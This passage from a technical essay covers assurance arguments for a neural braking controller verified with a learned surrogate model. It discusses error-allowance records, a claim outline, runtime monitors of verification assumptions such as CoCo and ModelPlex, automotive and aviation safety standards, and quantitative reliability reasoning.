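The combined entries must fit within the allowances used in the proof. At 15.3 m/s, a timing error of 0.1 ms shifts the car's position by about 0.0015 m. Added to the model's error of 0.008 m, this stays within the verifier's allowance of 0.01 m per step. The actuation and arithmetic entries add up to 0.0491, just inside the allowance of 0.05. If the model team and the timing team each used the full 0.01 m, each record would look correct on its own, but the proof would no longer cover the car.

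The remaining fields concern what happens after release.

| Link | Owner | If it fails | How anyone would notice | Changes that cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Vehicle dynamics team | The car may leave the tube, and the 5.5 m margin is no longer guaranteed | Measured speed departs from predicted speed | New tires, a higher load limit, a retrained surrogate |
| Sensing | Perception team | The car may brake late or not at all | Two different sensors disagree | New sensor, mounting position or firmware |
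| Actuation | Brake supplier | The car stops later; at half force it has about 1.4 m left | The car slows too little during ordinary braking | New pads, hydraulic unit or brake software |
| Timing | Computing platform team | The car travels 0.08 m farther than predicted in a period that is 5 ms late | A hardware timer counts late periods | New processor, scheduler or additional program |
| Arithmetic | Verification team | The proof may have been wrong from the start | Not on the road; only by repeating the proof or replaying recorded readings | New compiler, math library, chip or verifier version |

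Retraining the controller invalidates all five entries. The 99 stops no longer represent the retrained controller's drives, it may take longer to compute, and its weights need a new rounding bound and a new proof.

These records cover only the five families. The tags Li and colleagues developed for their survey are a useful checklist for what the families leave out, such as faults, tampering and human behavior.

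### The argument as an outline

With the records in place, the argument itself can stay short:

- Claim 1: In at least 97 percent of stops, a car that starts in the verified cell stays short of the obstacle until it has stopped.
  - Context: True distance from 30 to 30.6 m and true speed from 15 to 15.3 m/s at the start; dry, level road; daylight; stationary obstacle; both brake circuits working and the brakes already on.
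  - Strategy: Induction over the control steps.
    - Justification: The written proof that the premises imply the conclusion.
    - Claim 2: The computed tube never touches d = 0 and stays inside the domain of every record.
      - Evidence: The verifier's output.
    - Claim 3: The model record is correct.
      - Evidence: Prediction errors from the 99 stops.
    - Claim 4: The sensing record is correct.
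      - Evidence: Comparison with reference instruments.
    - Claim 5: The actuation record is correct.
      - Evidence: Braking forces from the 99 stops.
      - Assumption: Replacement pads match the tested ones. The supplier supports this in its own case.
    - Claim 6: The timing record is correct.
      - Evidence: Scheduling analysis and timer logs.
    - Claim 7: The arithmetic record is correct.
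      - Evidence: Rounding bound, and the second verifier's output.
    - Claim 8: The installed controller is the verified one.
      - Evidence: Matching checksums, and a replay of recorded readings.
    - Claim 9: Keeping d above 0 is enough to prevent harm.
      - Evidence: The hazard analysis.
    - Claim 10: The 99 stops are exchangeable with customers' stops.
      - Undeveloped.

In this outline, the surrogate proof is the evidence for Claim 2. The 97 percent figure comes from the union bound, since three statistical links can each fail in 1 percent of stops. Claim 10 is undeveloped because an engineer chose the track, the weather and the drivers. Until someone supports Claim 10, the 97 percent applies to further stops on that track and not to customers' stops.

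### Monitoring the assumptions on the road

Evidence collected before release can go out of date, so some researchers check the assumptions while the system runs. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a framework called CoCo, which has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is sufficient for safety.
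2. Build a monitor for each assumption. It reads the sensor data so far and outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds.
3. Combine the confidences into one number. If safety requires both of two assumptions, the simplest rule is to multiply them.

Raw monitor outputs are often too high or too low. The second step therefore includes calibration, which rescales the outputs using data where the engineer knows whether the assumption held. For the braking car, this requires recordings made with reference instruments.

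The combined confidence estimates the chance of safety well under three conditions. First, the verified model has to account for most of the real system's safe behavior. Let e₁ be an upper bound on the probability that a run the model can't produce is still safe. Second, violating the assumptions should usually lead to failure. Let e₂ be an upper bound on the probability that a run of the model is safe when it violates them. Third, the combined confidence has to match the probability that the assumptions hold, with an average error of at most e₃. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average gap between the combined confidence and the true chance of safety is then at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

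For the braking car, e₂ could be large. A car with half its braking force violates the actuation assumption but can still stop in time, so the monitor would often warn before a safe stop, which is more a nuisance than a danger. A separate theorem limits only overconfidence. It doesn't need the first two conditions, only that the assumptions are sufficient for safety and that the monitor isn't overconfident about them.

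The proofs about combining monitors cover only two assumptions and treat them as independent once the combined confidence is known. Multiplying the monitors' confidences is conservative when a shared cause makes the assumptions fail together, and too optimistic when they tend to fail on different drives. This is the opposite of what Ruchkin and colleagues say about the conditional independence, which they call conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure.

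The tests of CoCo used two simulated systems with neural controllers. The first was a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. It had 2,002 runs on hills of two steepnesses, only one of which fit the verified model. The second was an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, with 194 runs. This test is closer to the surrogate problem because the verified model was a linear approximation identified from data, and a detailed simulator stood in for the real vehicle. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the vehicle's runs.

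Each system had one monitor that checked whether the state was in the verified region and another that checked whether recent readings fit the model. In the table, the ranking score is the probability that a moment from a safe run gets a higher confidence than a moment from an unsafe run, so guessing scores 0.5. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeded the observed frequency of safety in any of ten confidence ranges.

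| Source of confidence | Hill car, ranking | Hill car, overconfidence | Underwater vehicle, ranking | Underwater vehicle, overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian update on both | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

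Combining the monitors helped in both systems. The Bayesian method ranked the underwater runs best but was badly overconfident on the hill car, so a method's confidence estimates can still be unreliable even if it ranks runs well. The last two methods also need data that record both monitors and both assumptions together.

An overconfidence of 0.18 means a stated confidence of 95 percent could actually be 77 percent. When Ruchkin and colleagues tuned the calibration to be more cautious, the hill car's product barely improved, because one monitor's highest confidences became less cautious. They suggest using the confidence as an early warning instead of a final decision on safety.

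ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, gives a yes-or-no answer instead. It starts from a model already proved safe in differential dynamic logic and derives a formula about two successive states. If the measured states satisfy the formula, the model allows a step from the first to the second, so the safety proof covers that step. If they don't, a fallback controller takes over. The derivation comes with its own proof, which Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge as an advantage of monitors built from a formal model. CoCo can use monitors that don't fit a formal model, but it then depends on calibration data.

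### Failures that a monitor misses or catches late

Sensor error limits both kinds of monitor. Suppose one of the car's two brake circuits fails at the start of a stop from 30 m and 15.3 m/s, with the command at 0.6. The car then loses 0.208 m/s per step instead of 0.289, a shortfall of 0.081. Each speed reading may be off by 0.1 m/s, so a check on two successive readings has to tolerate 0.2 m/s for the sensor plus about 0.03 for the model and brake allowances, or about 0.23 in total. The shortfall is smaller than this, so with accurate readings the check would never raise an alarm.

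Comparing readings nine steps (0.45 s) apart always reveals the fault. By then the shortfall is 0.73 m/s, and even if sensor error hides 0.2 m/s of it, the rest exceeds the tolerance of 0.50 m/s. If the fallback then brakes fully, and dead time is ignored, the car stops with about 6 m to spare instead of 1.4 m. If both circuits had failed, the alarm would come just as quickly, but the car could not brake.

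Some links can fail without any sign in the car's own readings. If the range sensor always reads 4 m too far, every change in distance still looks right, and a check on changes will pass until the car hits the obstacle. A second sensor of a different kind could reveal the offset. A bug in the verifier is also invisible, since the car may stay inside the faulty tube. A single drive can't show that failures have risen from 1 percent of stops to 3 percent, so Claim 10 needs data from the whole fleet. If the camera misses an obstacle, the monitor may have nothing to compare with its predictions until the car is too close to stop.

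### Current standards

Standards set different requirements for the neural controller, which runs in the car, and the surrogate, which doesn't. The main automotive document for the controller is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). According to its introduction, the range of applications is too wide for detailed requirements, so the document focuses on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. It has sections on virtual and physical testing, confidence in software tools, and periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release.

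Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of its requirements. Three of them bear directly on the links:

- Each refined safety requirement must trace back to its origin, which may be a higher-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure.
- If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the larger system.
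- The developers must identify differences between the development environment and the one in which the software will run, and evaluate their effect on safety.

The second is a domain of validity with an owner on the other side, and the third would include a change of arithmetic. The 2024 edition is still the first. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) was proposed as an additional part, but since March 2026 it has been at stage 00.98, ISO's code for an abandoned proposal.

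UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Its third and latest edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show, among other things, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true in the field.

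AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems, provides a safety-case pattern for each stage of a learned component's life cycle. Bagheri and colleagues divide the argument into development and deployment, as AMLAS does, but leave the deployment branch undeveloped. Most of the links in a surrogate proof would belong in that branch.

Aviation guidance addresses formal proofs more directly. DO-333, the 2011 formal methods supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, asks developers to justify that each analysis method is sound and to describe and justify every assumption behind an analysis. But it was written for conventional software, and a learned plant model raises questions about the whole aircraft. Rushby makes a similar distinction for the 737 MAX, placing its flaws under ARP 4754A, the guidance on complex aircraft systems, rather than DO-178C.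 The engineering society SAE has since revised ARP 4754A as ARP 4754B.

The surrogate produces evidence and never runs in the car, so rules about simulators fit it better than rules about onboard AI. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on November 5, 2026 that ISO had published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The scheme covers how well the simulation performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. A surrogate's error bound would be evidence of how well the simulation performs, and its domain of validity would limit how testers could use the simulation.

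The scheme supports two United Nations regulations on automated driving: a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and to show that their simulations and other tests are credible. A co-chair of the working group explained in a session reported by GlobalAutoRegs that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a draft document, dated November 13, 2026, that offers guidance on test environments and the structure of the safety case.

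Regulation 185 isn't final yet. The Secretary-General received the draft on July 28, 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of being notified. That period runs until at least late January 2027.

### Paperwork, bias and false precision

A team can fill in all eight fields without learning anything about the car. Hawkins's worked example is a network that detects stop signs on British roads. One requirement is that the training images represent what the vehicle's camera will capture, including the effect of its mounting position. The images came from a different camera in Germany. The justification is that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution, which doesn't address the mounting position. The example is deliberately simplified, but a real record could have the same gap and still look complete.

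Records are more useful when software reads them. The verifier can take its allowances directly from the records, so nobody can change a bound without rerunning the proof. The program that assembles each software release can also compare the current compiler, controller and sensor firmware with the list of cancelling changes, and block the release if one of them has changed. This check can't detect new brake pads fitted at a garage, so the outline has an assumption about them.

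Confirmation bias is harder to fix, because the people who write the case usually want it to succeed. SCSC considers critical review essential and recommends a dialectical approach, in which reviewers add counterarguments to the diagram. Fortiss, a German research institute, calls such a counterargument a defeater and says it can challenge any element, including an assumption. For Claim 4, a defeater might be that the test track had no low sun. The owner would then have to answer it with evidence or narrow the domain. Hawkins also has people outside the development team create the verification data. For the braking car, a separate team could try to find a stop that violates one of the recorded assumptions, and the case could report how hard they tried.

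The objection about numbers is the most serious of the three. The figure "at least 97 percent" leaves out the judged entries for timing and arithmetic and the undeveloped Claim 10, although it sounds exact. Confidence in a verifier isn't a frequency over drives, so the case should report the statistical figure and list the judgments beside it.

The figure is also far too low for a road vehicle. Rushby suggests a target for self-driving cars of five fatal accidents per billion miles, or about one per ten million hours at 20 mph. A car that leaves the tube usually doesn't kill anyone, but no plausible number of test stops would close a gap this large.

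His answer is to combine test experience with earlier confidence from the assurance case. Suppose the case justifies 90 percent confidence that a system has no faults, and the system then survives m uses without failure. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would also have survived those m uses. The probability of surviving another 10m is then

(0.9 + 0.1 x¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1 x)

The least favorable value of x is about 0.78, which gives 0.927. Rushby notes that without any earlier confidence, m successful uses barely justify expecting m more.

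This formula can't be applied directly to the braking car, because nobody can claim that the car has no faults when its records say the links may fail in up to 3 percent of stops. Zhao and colleagues use a family of methods that can also start from a weaker claim, such as 90 percent confidence that the probability of failure is below a stated limit, and then assume the least favorable distribution consistent with that claim. These methods still require the mix of driving conditions to stay the same, which Zhao and colleagues call a major challenge for every argument from field experience.
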